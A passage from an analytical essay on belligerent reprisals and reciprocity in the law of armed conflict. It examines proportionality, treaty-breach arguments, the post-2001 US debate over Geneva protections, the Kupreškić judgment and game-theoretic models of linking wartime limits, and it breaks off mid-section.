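Blue would also measure its response differently if it wanted to restore parity rather than enforce the law. It would consider what Red has gained instead of what will make Red stop. Shooting prisoners may bring Red only a small military advantage, so parity might justify a weaker response than the horror of the crime suggests. Parity might also justify a response that has no hope of changing Red's conduct, although the law of reprisals forbids such a response.

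Romani also thinks that reprisals can help enemies settle disputed rules. A side can signal which conduct it will accept by hitting a new kind of target or sparing an old one. A response that is not in kind is a poor signal. If Red claims that captured saboteurs are not prisoners of war and shoots them, a Blue strike on a power station shows that Blue is angry, but not how Blue thinks Red should treat saboteurs.

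The theory helps to explain why governments retaliate by breaking unrelated limits, but it does not show that they should. In the Lieber Institute's *Concluding Thoughts*, Romani denies wanting to legitimise reprisals, asks whether their function justifies the lives lost, and proposes channels for enemies to discuss the rules during a war. Veronika Bílková, in the Institute's *Enforcement, Reciprocity, and the Elusive NIAC Dimension*, objects that the theory leaves humanitarian protection open to bargaining.

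### Threats to respond in another domain

Strategists make a related argument about deterrence by cross-domain threats, which are threats to answer an attack in one domain, such as the sea, the air or computer networks, with action in another. In 2011, for example, the United States reserved the right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace by all necessary means, including military force.

The reasoning resembles the argument from asymmetry. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on computer networks has more to lose from cyberattacks than an enemy with few networks, so a threat to reply in kind may not frighten that enemy. Cyber weapons also make poor threats because revealing one lets the enemy fix the weakness it exploits, whereas bombers remain dangerous after the enemy has seen them.

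Many of these threats do not involve dropping a limit. If Blue and Red are already at war and Red disables Blue's hospital computers, Blue may bomb a Red army headquarters, as it could before the attack. In peacetime, a state that wants to bomb in answer to a cyberattack needs a legal ground other than countermeasures, such as self-defence. An arbitral tribunal held in 2007, in a dispute between Guyana and Suriname, that countermeasures may not involve the use of force. The proportional view applies when the threatened act would cross a limit that Blue now observes, for instance if Blue has spared Red's power stations and threatens to bomb them after the next attack on its hospitals.

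Defenders of such threats hope to deter violations and never carry the threats out. The US government has argued that the bans on reprisals in Additional Protocol I remove a significant deterrent that protects civilians on all sides. Schmitt warns that states which keep the option of reprisals open, even if they never use it, make it easier for a government like Russia's to present its own crimes as reprisals.

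Proportion also restricts what Blue can threaten. A threat to destroy Red's whole electricity grid might deter better than a threat to hit one station. But if Blue intends to stay within the law, it cannot carry out the larger threat after a small breach, and Red may guess this.

### How many power stations equal one massacre

All these arguments assume that Blue can compare unlike harms. Suppose Red has shot 40 prisoners, and Blue expects a strike on one power station to kill 4 people at the site and 12 more in hospitals and homes that lose electricity. To respond in proportion, Blue must decide how many stations it may hit.

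| What Blue compares | Red's breach | One strike | Strikes within proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deaths | 40 | 4 | up to 10 |
| All expected deaths | 40 | 16 | up to 2 |
| Military effect | 200 guards freed for the front | trains halted across a province | perhaps none |
| Seriousness of the rule | killing helpless captives | damaging a civilian object | no number follows |

Different legal formulas support different rows. Kalshoven compares the damage and suffering on each side, which favours counting all the deaths. The Institute of International Law, a body of scholars, wrote in its 1880 Oxford Manual that a reprisal must not exceed the "measure of the infraction", which could refer to the seriousness of the rule. The International Law Commission starts from the injury suffered but adds the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. The third row is closest to Romani's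 idea of parity. So, on the same facts, Blue can stay within proportion on one reading and exceed it five times over on another.

Defenders reasonably reply that the law only needs to identify clear excess. Nobody needs an exact ratio to condemn the German killing squads that murdered 2,100 Jews in alleged reprisal for the deaths of 21 soldiers. In a 1928 arbitration over German attacks on Portuguese Angola, the tribunal likewise thought it enough to rule out reprisals "out of all proportion" to the original act. But this sets only a loose limit. When the Commission wrote its own rule for countermeasures, it required them to be "commensurate" with the injury because it feared that banning only excess would leave too much room for abuse.

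Defenders can also point out that commanders already make such comparisons, because before an ordinary attack they must weigh the civilians they expect to kill against the military advantage they expect to gain. As Schmitt notes, the Defense Department accepts that these decisions involve moral as well as military judgement. If the difficulty of comparing unlike things defeated the law of reprisals, it would also defeat much of the law on targeting. That seems right, so the comparison is not meaningless. But a commander planning an ordinary attack is trying to win a battle and treats civilian deaths as an unwanted side effect, while a cabinet planning a reprisal wants to cause harm that the enemy will feel, and has just learned that the enemy murdered its soldiers.

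### Who decides, and what the enemy sees

Blue's cabinet is judging its own case. The Commission holds that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk and may have to answer for misjudging the facts or the law. Blue's leaders could also have to answer for a misjudged reprisal after the war, as Martić did, but by then the reprisal would be long over, and during the war Red's opinion matters most.

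Kalshoven observes that the enemy often regards a reprisal as a plain violation that justifies reprisals in return. Red's government may believe in good faith that the dead prisoners were trying to escape, or that the court that condemned them was fair. Red's lawyers can then cite the same law of reprisals to support a response.

Even if both sides agree on the facts, they may weigh them differently. Suppose each government counts the enemy's blows as 50% heavier than its own, and always replies with what it sincerely believes is an exactly proportionate blow. Blue's first strike has a size of 1. Red sees 1.5 and replies with 1.5, which Blue sees as 2.25. By the fourth reply, the blows are about five times the size of the first strike, and each government still believes it has never exceeded proportion. Responses in kind can escalate in the same way, but the two sides can at least count the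 same things. When Blue answers deaths with blackouts, the sides have to compare different kinds of harm, which gives each more room to favour itself.

The conditions on reprisals offer some protection. If Blue publishes its evidence, names the breach, states in advance what it will do and then stops as promised, Red has less reason to mistake the reprisal for a new campaign. Blue can also hold back. In the example, a government that replies with less than two-thirds of what it considers proportionate will make each blow smaller than the last. But restraint weakens the pressure on Red. The power-station strikes meant to stop the killing of prisoners harmed Red by 6 a month. Reduced by a third, they harm it by 4, exactly what it gains from the killings, so Red no longer has a reason to stop.

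## The view that a side that breaks the rules loses their protection

On this view, Red has put itself outside the rules by killing prisoners and can no longer appeal to any of them. Its breach releases Blue from all its limits at once, so Blue does not have to work out how many attacks on power stations would match one massacre. A breach of any limit releases every limit, so every cell of the release table is full.

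The argument has three premises:

1. The rules of war are a single bargain, in which each side accepts limits in return for the other side's doing the same.
2. A party that seriously breaks a bargain cannot claim its benefits.
3. Red has seriously broken the rules.

On this view, Blue therefore no longer owes Red any of the restraint it promised. Blue may use gas or sink hospital ships as freely as it may kill prisoners.

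### Support from the law of treaties

The premise about broken bargains has good legal support. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* gives the general rule for what a state may do when another breaks a treaty. If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one allows the other to end the treaty or suspend it "in whole or in part". If there are many parties, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or end it, and a state that the breach specially affects can suspend it between itself and the offender. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The rule reflects an older principle that nobody has to keep an agreement with a partner who does not keep it. Chatinakrob, in *Material Breach and its Exception*, describes this principle as part of customary law.

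Killing prisoners plainly violates an essential provision of a treaty on prisoners. Under the general rule, Blue could therefore suspend the whole treaty towards Red, including provisions on food and letters that Red has kept. The single-bargain view depends on that step from one broken provision to the whole treaty. But Article 60(5) exempts provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people from this rule, so Article 60 supports the principle about bargains much better than it supports a right for Blue to kill anyone.

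Some older treaties contained a *general participation clause*, which made a convention inapplicable in a war if any belligerent was not a party to it. Under the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, the rules on land warfare applied only if every belligerent had joined. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles, stopped binding its parties once a non-party entered the war. Peeler (2016) recounts in *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the Russian jurist Fyodor de Martens defended the Hague clause by comparing the laws of war to a mutual insurance association, whose by-laws bind only its members.

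These clauses are a precedent for losing a whole set of rules at once, but they could take effect without anyone breaking a rule. If a small state that had never signed the convention joined the war on Red's side, Blue and Red would both be free of the convention, even if both had obeyed it. Each clause also released states only from its own convention. France went further in the First World War and claimed that German breaches had ended the Hague Convention between the two countries.

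States left the clause out of the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Parties must now follow the Conventions among themselves even if a state that has not joined them enters the war, and must also follow them toward that state if it accepts and applies them. If that state stopped applying them, it would lose this protection, which is close to the single-bargain view. Every state has since joined the Conventions, so this provision no longer affects any state.

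### The argument about the Taliban and al-Qaeda

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States had to decide how to treat the fighters it captured in Afghanistan. Some officials in the Bush administration argued that neither the Taliban, who controlled most of the country, nor al-Qaeda had tried to obey the laws of war, so their fighters could not claim prisoner-of-war status. According to Peeler, Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, later wrote that the captives had "effectively waived the privileges accorded to regular soldiers". John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote that one side's flagrant breach of a bargain generally releases the other, but also that al-Qaeda had made no bargain. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an organisation cannot break a bargain it never made.

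The same intuition came up over captives in Iraq. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised that civilians captured there as suspected terrorists were still citizens of a sovereign country, and that international law protected them whatever crimes they had committed. According to *Legal Cover-Uncovered*, Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, could not understand how the laws of war could protect terrorists who violated them.

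Officials also made arguments that did not depend on a breach. In a February 2002 order, quoted in *Bush Ordered “Humane” Treatment in Feb. 2002. Then What?* (2004), President Bush stated that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda because, among other reasons, al-Qaeda was not a party to them. Justice Department lawyers argued that Afghanistan was a failed state, unable to carry out its treaties.

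Another argument was that the captured fighters had never met the criteria in Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention, the treaty on prisoners of war. Members of a militia qualify only if the militia has a responsible commander, wears a distinctive sign, carries its arms openly and follows the laws of war. People easily confuse this argument with the argument from breach because the last criterion concerns violations, but fighters who never met the criteria had no right to prisoner-of-war status to lose. *Yoo, Unrepentant* (2004) quotes a newspaper article in which Yoo seems to have combined the two arguments. He wrote that the Taliban "lost its right" to that status because it had no uniforms or responsible commanders and systematically violated the laws of war.

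The two arguments also differ in how much protection a fighter loses. A fighter who fails the criteria loses one legal status but keeps other protections, whereas on the single-bargain view he would have none left. In a post on the Cambridge Blog (2019), Peeler points out that denying a captive prisoner-of-war status does not make it legal to torture him. Yoo accepted this too, in a 2004 article reproduced by The Torture Database, because a separate treaty and American criminal law both forbid torture.

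The government's lawyers were wary of relying on breach alone. In January 2002 William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, objected to a draft opinion on the subject, calling suspension of the Geneva Conventions contrary to international law and "procedurally unavailable" (Taft, 2002). The Justice Department's final memorandum, dated 22 January, called the issue a close one but concluded that a state could suspend the Conventions in certain circumstances. Four days later Jay Bybee, who had signed it, noted that the office had not found a material breach of the prisoner convention, and advised against public statements suggesting that a Taliban breach had "released us from our obligations" (Bybee, 2002, *Memorandum From Alberto Gonzales to the President*).

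One difficulty for the Justice Department was that a state that withdraws from the Geneva Conventions during a war stays bound until the war is over. The department inferred that the drafters had left suspension open, because they dealt with withdrawal but did not mention suspension. It seems at least as likely that drafters who made a state wait to withdraw did not mean to let it stop complying at once by suspending the Conventions instead.

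In *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, Peeler doubts that law settled the matter. The United States had treated captured Viet Cong fighters as prisoners of war even though they also broke the rules. Peeler explains the different treatment in the two wars by the number of Americans in enemy hands, which was large in Vietnam and very small in Afghanistan. If this explanation is right, the government relied on the enemy's breaches when doing so put few of its own soldiers at risk.

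### Which rights a wrongdoer loses

Philosophers have developed a similar idea about criminals. According to forfeiture theories of punishment, the state may lock up a thief because he lost a right that protects everyone else when he stole. Supporters disagree about which rights a wrongdoer loses.

Alan Goldman argues in *The Paradox of Punishment* (1979) that a criminal loses only the rights he has violated, or equivalent ones. A penalty limited to those rights may be too small to deter. Suppose a thief gains £1,000 from each theft, keeps the money even if caught, and knows that the police catch one thief in five. A fine of £1,000 costs him £200 per theft on average, so stealing still pays. The fine would have to exceed £5,000 to deter him, which is far more than he has forfeited. Goldman's paradox is that a penalty large enough to deter the thief violates rights he still has.

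In *The Rights Forfeiture Theory of Punishment* (2012), Christopher Wellman defends forfeiture without requiring the right lost to match the right violated. He argues that a wrongdoer forfeits the right not to be punished. This explains why the state may imprison a fraudster who never imprisoned anyone, and why it need not torture a torturer. A shoplifter can lose the right not to be punished and still have a right not to be hanged. Wellman's account does not settle how severe a punishment may be, which he regards as a problem for every theory of punishment.

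In war, Goldman's view corresponds to the diagonal of the release table, and his paradox corresponds to the complaint that a matching response can be too weak. If Blue discovers only one in five of Red's massacres, an equal response to each one it discovers may not make Red stop. Wellman's view would allow Blue to impose a different kind of sanction, which is closer to the proportional view. Neither view fills all twenty-five cells of the table. To fill them all, a wrongdoer would have to lose every right after one serious wrong, like a medieval outlaw, whom anyone could kill. Hardly anyone now believes that even murderers lose every right. Prison guards, for example, may not starve or beat them.

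Defenders can reply that outlawry made more sense where no court could reach the offender, as is still the case in war. The Justice Department's memorandum makes a version of this argument. Red Cross visits and impartial inquiries need the offender's cooperation, an embargo may have little effect, and trials have to wait until the war ends and may depend on the offender losing. A ban on suspension would therefore reward violations. These weaknesses are real and show that Blue needs some remedy, but not that the remedy has to include gas.

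### One bargain or many

The way states made the rules is evidence against the premise that they are a single bargain. Blue's duty not to kill prisoners comes from the Third Geneva Convention, and its duty to spare hospital ships comes from the Second. Separate treaties ban gas and protect civilian power stations. Blue owes respect for the neutral border to its neighbour. States joined these agreements at different times, and some joined only a few. Article 60 applies to each treaty separately, so even without its exception for humanitarian protections, Red's killing of prisoners would let Blue suspend only the prisoner convention.

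Suspension can be narrower still in practice. The Justice Department cites a dispute from 1876, when Britain released two fugitives whom the United States wanted extradited. President Grant responded by suspending the extradition clause of an 1842 treaty with Britain. He left the rest of the treaty in force, and the clause took effect again once Britain resumed extraditions. The memorandum presents this as a precedent for suspending treaties, but Grant's response was a clear example of matching.

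Defenders of this view can say that the separate texts express one underlying exchange. Yoo wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that the Geneva Convention protects civilians by restricting violence to combatants, and in return protects soldiers who obey the rules. Some breaches do damage several rules at once. As Peeler recounts, Yoo and James Ho argued that it is unfair to ask soldiers to spare civilians if people who look like civilians regularly attack them. This is a reason to link the limits that depend on telling soldiers and civilians apart, but it has no bearing on Blue's duty to its neutral neighbour.

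Another problem is treating every limit as something the bargain created. If a client stops paying, a builder may stop work on the house, but he may not burn it down, because his duty not to burn houses never came from the contract. Blue's restraint towards the power stations that feed arms factories is like the builder's duty to keep working, because it rests only on a promise. The duty not to shoot helpless captives is more like the duty not to burn houses, and it would remain even if Red's breach cancelled every agreement between the two states.

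### The people who pay for the breach

Even if all the rules did form one bargain, the parties to it would be Red and Blue, while the people who lost its protection would be prisoners, patients and civilians. A Red conscript whom Blue captured in the first week of the war cannot have killed anyone in Red's camps in the tenth. Forfeiture theories strengthen this objection to the single-bargain view, because they hold that a person loses a right through something he did. In 1944 the French Forces of the Interior, a resistance army, executed eighty German prisoners in reprisal. To justify this by forfeiture, one would have to show that each of the eighty had done something to lose his right to life.

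The Oxford Manual of 1880 accepted reprisals but admitted that they were an exception to the rule "that an innocent person ought not to suffer for the guilty". At a conference in 1921, the British delegate Lord Younger opposed a ban on reprisals against prisoners because no state could reasonably be expected to give up such an effective weapon. He was arguing from necessity, not claiming that the prisoners had forfeited their protection.

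A better reply is that people share in their state's gains and losses. Red's citizens suffer under embargoes and pay reparations for a war they may have opposed. On this view, a prisoner gained his protection as a member of Red's army and loses it in the same way. This is plausible for benefits that belong to the state, such as Blue's promise about the power stations, but much less plausible for a man's life, because Red never had the right to trade it away.

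The view is easier to defend for volunteers in an organisation whose purpose is to kill civilians, since joining is a choice to take part, but somebody still has to establish who joined. *Yoo, Unrepentant* contains the reply that people do not forfeit their humanity by joining al-Qaeda or the Taliban, let alone by being accused of it. The legal scholar Ruth Wedgwood, whom Peeler quotes, argued that the Taliban leadership had become party to al-Qaeda's violations when it sheltered Osama bin Laden. That may be true of the leaders, but it does not follow that a Taliban recruit who had never met anyone from al-Qaeda was also party to them.

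### An enemy with nothing left to lose

Once Blue has dropped all its limits, Red has less reason to keep its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of Blue's five limits is worth 3 units a month to Red. Red kills prisoners, Blue drops all five limits, and Red loses 15 units a month. Red then considers using gas, which would gain it 1. If Blue had dropped only its limit on killing prisoners, it could answer gas by dropping another limit, and Red would lose 3 more, so Red would do better to hold back. But Blue has no limits left to drop, so Red loses nothing more by using gas.

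Defenders can answer that a threatened loss of 15 should prevent the first breach better than a threatened loss of 3. They can add that Blue may keep some limits voluntarily and threaten to drop them later. Yoo, in the Los Angeles Times (2004), called the humane treatment President Bush had ordered for captured terrorists "more generous than required". But if Blue holds back its gas to stop Red from using any, it is following the matching rule for gas, whatever it believes it is entitled to do.

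A different reply is that some enemies will break every rule anyway. Eric Posner, a law professor, argued in 2006 that better or worse conditions for American detainees would not affect how al-Qaeda treated captured Americans. If so, the United States had no restraint from al-Qaeda to lose. But it is hard to tell which enemies will break every rule. In 1942 German forces captured Free French troops at Bir Hakeim, in Libya. Germany's armistice with the Vichy government made these men outlaws, and Germany had already committed enormous crimes elsewhere. According to Peeler, Germany still treated them as prisoners of war because it feared what the Allies might do to the Germans they held.

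## The view that no breach releases a humanitarian limit

The views so far all make Blue's duties depend to some degree on Red's behaviour. Another view is that Red's behaviour makes no difference when a limit protects people. On this view, Blue must still feed and shelter its Red prisoners and spare Red's hospital ships, even if Red kills every soldier it captures.

Peeler traces the history of this position in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025). The nineteenth-century founders of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that the law would lose its moral purpose if care for the wounded depended on what the enemy did. But the Lieber Code of 1863 justified humane treatment of prisoners by the hope that the enemy would return it. After the Second World War, reformers rejected that reasoning because it could be used to excuse cruelty by saying the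 other side had started it.

### What "in all circumstances" rules out

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 open with the same article, known as Common Article 1. In it, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances".

The closing phrase means that the duty does not depend on which side started the war. According to the Lieber Institute's *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2024), it also frees the duty "to some extent" from reciprocity. The article qualifies the point because one author doubts that reciprocity has entirely disappeared from the law of war. It still reports broad agreement that most duties under the Conventions do not depend on the enemy's compliance.

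Blue's lawyers might try to avoid this promise by arguing that Red's breach allows Blue to suspend the prisoner convention, or that the convention still binds Blue but Blue is carrying out a reprisal. Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention rules out suspension by making an exception for provisions that protect people. States had to ban reprisals separately, and each ban covers only the people and objects it names.

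### Which reprisals remain open

Moir sets out how the bans accumulated.

| Target of the reprisal | Year of the ban | States that must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | 1929, renewed in 1949 | all |
| The wounded, sick and shipwrecked, medical staff, hospitals, hospital ships | 1949 | all |
| Civilians in the enemy's hands | 1949 | all |
| Cultural property | 1954 | parties to the Hague convention on cultural property |
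| Other civilians, civilian objects, crops, waterworks, the environment, dams, nuclear power stations | 1977 | the 174 parties to Additional Protocol I, with a British reservation |
| Enemy forces still fighting | no general ban | not applicable |

The last row does not rule out the reprisals with unlawful weapons or methods that Casey-Maslen and Moir describe. The larger gap is in the protection of civilians in their own country who are within range of enemy bombs. More than twenty states are not party to the Protocol, and several of them fight wars fairly often. They include India, Pakistan, Türkiye, Iran, Israel and the United States.

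Three of these states went to war on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. In March President Trump threatened to "hit and obliterate their various power plants" if Iran did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers US Israel Iran and the Laws of War* (2026). None of the three had accepted the Protocol's ban on reprisals against civilian objects such as power stations. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the war doubts that any party's conduct met the conditions for a lawful reprisal. It also says one can reasonably argue that some of the Protocol's bans now bind every state as customary law, but acknowledges that others contest this. Human Rights Watch treats the ban on reprisals against civilians as applying to the war.

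Joining the Protocol does not always settle whether a state may take reprisals against civilians, either. Britain made a reservation in 1998, and Germany and Italy declared that they would answer serious and systematic violations with "all means admissible under international law". Moir notes that this wording leaves the question open, because such reprisals are not admissible if the law forbids them. Germany has since accepted the ban as customary law.

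Moir argues in the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I* (2024) that the British reservation is invalid, because a state may not attach a reservation that conflicts with a treaty's object and purpose. At the drafting conference, Mexico warned that a reservation on this point would undermine the Protocol's basis. No state has objected to the British reservation, but Moir points out that governments often stay silent about reservations they consider unlawful.

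### The Kupreškić judgment

The best-known judgment defending unconditional limits is *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), from the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal tried six Bosnian Croats over an attack on the Muslim inhabitants of the Bosnian village of Ahmići in April 1993. The defence suggested that such attacks were somehow justifiable because Muslims were allegedly doing the same to Croats, an argument lawyers call *tu quoque*, or "you too".

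The judges rejected it because it treats humanitarian law as a "narrow bilateral exchange". They held that a state owes most of these duties to the international community as a whole. This answers the view that the rules are a single bargain. Red might lose its claim to Blue's restraint by killing prisoners, but if Blue also owes that restraint to every other state, those states keep their claims.

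The judges also concluded that customary law forbids reprisals against civilians everywhere, including in states outside the Protocol. This conclusion is much more controversial. The judges admitted that they could not find the consistent state practice that customary law normally requires, and relied instead on the Martens Clause, a treaty passage that appeals to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

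Moir reports that the British military manual calls this reasoning unconvincing. The legal scholar Christopher Greenwood objected that the judges did not need to decide the point, because Croatia and Bosnia had both joined the Protocol and the villagers were already under their attackers' control. Moir accepts much of the criticism but finds one of the judges' arguments persuasive. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions forbids violence in civil wars against people who take no part in the fighting, and the International Court of Justice treats it as a minimum standard for every war. On this argument, it would be absurd to forbid a government from bombing its own civilians in reprisal but allow it to bomb a neighbour's.

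Moir concludes that a customary ban more likely than not exists. But it would not bind Britain or the United States, because a state that persistently objects while a customary rule is forming can remain outside it. The ICRC is more cautious and finds it hard to say either that the ban has become customary law or that a right to such reprisals survives.

### Why protection should not depend on a government's conduct

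The moral argument is that protection belongs to the person, so a Red prisoner keeps it whatever his government does. The ICTY observed that the victims of reprisals may share only their nationality and rulers with the wrongdoers.

Someone can defend reprisals while accepting that the victims are innocent. If Blue could save a hundred of its captured soldiers by killing ten Red prisoners, all 110 would be innocent, and the reprisal would leave more of them alive. In his Lieber Institute article, Moir concedes that Britain could defend its reservation along these lines, as a way to protect its own civilians. He answers that this makes enemy civilians a legitimate means to an end, which would also permit attacking them first. That is a good reply to someone who only counts lives, but it works less well against someone who would permit harm to innocent people only to stop a crime already under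 way, since that person can still condemn a first strike. Moir's comparison with prisoners is harder to answer. The law does not let a state kill enemy prisoners to protect its own, and it is hard to see why civilians should be worth less.

The practical argument is that governments will stretch any exception the law allows, because in wartime they judge for themselves whether it applies. An exception for bombing civilians in reprisal would also be broad from the start, because a reprisal need not be the same kind of act as the violation it answers. It would allow such bombing in response to the killing of prisoners as well as the bombing of civilians.

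The war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988 supports this worry. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, both states had condemned all reprisals against civilians. As Moir recounts, Iraq, and possibly Iran, later justified attacks on civilians as reprisals. In June 1984 the United Nations Secretary-General complained of the "reprisals and counter-reprisals" that followed such attacks. Some scholars think calling them reprisals was a flimsy excuse for attacks that both governments wanted to make anyway.

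But a government that can't call its attacks reprisals can find another excuse. Moir notes that Israel did not describe its strikes on Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 as reprisals. Its leaders spoke of revenge, while much of the international response was about self-defence. An absolute ban removes one justification, probably a tempting one, but a government that wants to hit civilians can still claim the target was military.

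### Bargaining over protection during the fighting

Romani's account of reprisals as a way to restore parity troubles defenders of unconditional limits. In the Lieber Institute's *Belligerent Reprisals Series*, Bílková agrees with Romani that warring parties retaliate for many reasons besides enforcing the law. But if this description is used to justify reprisals as a way to negotiate standards of conduct, the protection of prisoners and civilians becomes subject to "real-time bargaining" between the people fighting.

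For example, Blue might withdraw medical care from its prisoners in March to protest Red's shootings, then restore half of it in April because Red had shot fewer people. The two governments might be nearing an understanding, but a prisoner with an infected wound would suffer for it. Bílková also fears that parity would blur the line between a lawful reprisal and revenge. Since Romani denies wanting to legitimise reprisals, the objection mainly applies to anyone who would turn the theory into a legal standard.

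Peeler tries to keep reciprocity without retaliation, and in the Lieber Institute article of January 2026 adds a strategic form to the diffuse reciprocity described earlier. In the strategic form, Blue keeps the rules because restraint helps it win allies, gain civilians' cooperation and protest credibly when its own soldiers suffer. John McCain, a US senator and former prisoner of war, argued along these lines after 2001 for keeping to the Geneva rules. Peeler also sees humane treatment as a form of recognition, in which Blue acknowledges an enemy soldier as a person capable of restraint and can continue to do so after Red has stopped.

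This scheme still allows direct exchange if the two sides trade benefits. Peeler points to the regular prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine and to temporary truces for aid in Yemen. Blue could offer to return wounded captives if Red did the same. Red could then gain by behaving better, but its violations could not make Blue behave worse.

The offer only works if Red wants its soldiers back, and a government that shoots prisoners may not care much about its own soldiers. "Reciprocity" is also an odd name for recognition that does not depend on what the other side does. Peeler's proposal is more convincing as an account of how one-sided restraint can benefit the side that practises it.

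### The deterrent that Blue gives up

The main objection to unconditional restraint is that once Red knows no crime will change how Blue treats captured Red soldiers, it has one less reason not to commit crimes. The US government uses this reasoning when it complains that the Protocol's bans remove a deterrent.

Morrow (2014) gives this objection some support in the last chapter of *Order within Anarchy*, warning that "unilateral restraint can weaken deterrence through reciprocity". On Morrow's account, only the threat of retaliation can restrain autocracies, but they often do not fear it and may even welcome it. Blue therefore loses little by restraint against a government that is indifferent to its own captured soldiers, but much more against one that worries about them, as Germany apparently did at Bir Hakeim.

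Morrow also finds that when both sides have ratified a treaty, they show more restraint and respond more strongly to violations. This suggests that treaties work partly through the retaliation that the unconditional view rules out.

If Blue will not retaliate, Red has reason to stop only if it would lose more in other ways than it gains. Suppose again that killing prisoners gains Red 4 units a month. If Red's leaders count the risk of trials as a loss of 2 and an offended ally would withhold aid worth 3, Red does better to stop. If the ally does not care, Red loses only 2 and goes on killing.

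The ICTY's judges accepted that reprisals had some justification when they were practically the only effective means of enforcement, but in 2000 they thought prosecutions were "beginning to prove fairly efficacious" as an alternative. Moir doubts that recent wars support this view.

Pressure from other governments might help, and Common Article 1 may require it. The ICRC reads the duty to "ensure respect" as an obligation on all states to use their influence on offenders. In 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice, alleging in part that Germany had neglected this duty while supporting Israel. Germany accepted that it had to use its influence and replied that it had done so. The Lieber Institute article on Common Article 1 rejects the ICRC's reading because several states objected to it in 1949 and states have routinely ignored it since. If the ICRC's reading is wrong,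 other governments may help Blue's captured soldiers, but Common Article 1 does not require them to.

The objection may also leave out the benefits of restraint. Schmitt and Jensen (2026) argue in *Law as “Friction”* that people who assess a war systematically misjudge the effects of compliance if they treat it merely as a constraint. For Blue, a full assessment would include the aircraft that a reprisal diverts from military targets, the anger it arouses among Red's people and the neutral governments it alienates. Given these effects, Blue might be better off without reprisals even if Red goes on killing prisoners.

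Moir notes that the United States itself accepts that even lawful reprisals are unlikely to be effective, but this does not show that the threat of them is useless. When a threat works, nobody carries it out, so governments take reprisals mostly when deterrence has failed.

### Limits outside humanitarian law

On this view, no breach releases Blue's limits on prisoners and hospital ships, or its limit on gas if Blue has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so those columns in the release table are empty. For civilian power stations, the answer depends on whether Blue has joined the Protocol. If it has not, the answer depends on the customary rule, which is disputed. Blue may still withdraw its promise about the stations that feed arms factories.

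The argument does not cover the neutral border, because Article 60(5) concerns the protection of persons, while Blue's duty to stay out of the neighbour's territory protects another state. Suppose Red's forces shelter there and the neighbour cannot expel them, which gives Blue a lawful ground to enter. Blue has so far held back by choice, because it fears a wider war. When Red begins killing prisoners, humanitarian law governs how Blue must fight if it crosses the border, but not whether it should keep holding back.

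## Whether linking limits deters breaches or spreads them

Blue could make its restraint at the neighbour's border depend on how Red treats prisoners, or keep the two matters separate. Linking them can deter Red, which then has more to lose by killing prisoners. But if the killings happen anyway, or Blue wrongly believes that they have, two limits fall instead of one. Economists have worked out when the benefit outweighs the harm, mostly by studying firms that compete in several markets.

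### When a limit holds on its own

The standard tool is a *repeated game*, in which two players face the same choice period after period and can respond to what the other did earlier. Let each period be a month, and consider Red's choice about one limit. Blue faces the same kind of choice, and the limit survives only if neither side wants to break it. Three quantities matter:

- *g* is Red's one-time gain from breaking the limit while Blue still keeps it.
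- *v* is what Red gains each month when both sides keep the limit, compared with both ignoring it.
- *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight Red gives to next month compared with this month. It is low if Red's leaders are impatient or expect the war to end soon.

Suppose Blue answers a breach by dropping the same limit for the rest of the war. Red gains *g* at once and loses *v* in every later month. Next month's loss counts as *dv* today and the following month's as *d*²*v*, and the whole series adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*) times *v*. The limit therefore holds on its own if

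*g* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *v*.

If *d* is 0.8, the factor *d*/(1 − *d*) is 4. In the table, limit A tempts Red strongly and limit B does not.

| | Gain from breach (*g*) | Monthly value (*v*) | Future loss (4*v*) | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | no |
| B alone | 4 | 3 | 12 | yes |
| A and B linked | 14 | 5 | 20 | yes |

In the last row, Blue drops both limits if Red breaks either. Once Red decides to break one, it has no reason to keep the other, so its total gain from breaking both should be compared with its total loss from Blue dropping both. Red's net loss on limit B is larger than its net gain on limit A, so linking the limits deters Red from breaking either.

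Bernheim and Whinston (1990) formalized this idea in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*. Two airlines might keep fares high on a route where each is tempted to undercut the other, because each fears a price war on another route. This restraint is bad for the public, unlike restraint in war, but the mathematics is the same. Bernheim and Whinston also found that linking identical markets adds nothing, because it doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss. In *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, Spagnolo (1999) found an exception when each further loss hurts more than the one before. If Red's public could bear losing either its electricity or its captured soldiers but not both, a link would deter Red even if the two limits were otherwise alike.

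The argument from asymmetry also fits the formula. If Blue holds no prisoners, *v* is zero or less, and only a link to another limit can give Red a reason to hold back.

Real markets provide some support. *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) cites studies of airlines, hotels, cement makers and other industries whose results are consistent with weaker competition between firms that meet in many markets. But these firms may also differ from others in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether meeting in many markets itself weakens competition.

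### When a link loses a limit that would have held

The same link can do harm if Red cares less about the future. With the gains and values in the table, the outcome depends on *d* as follows.

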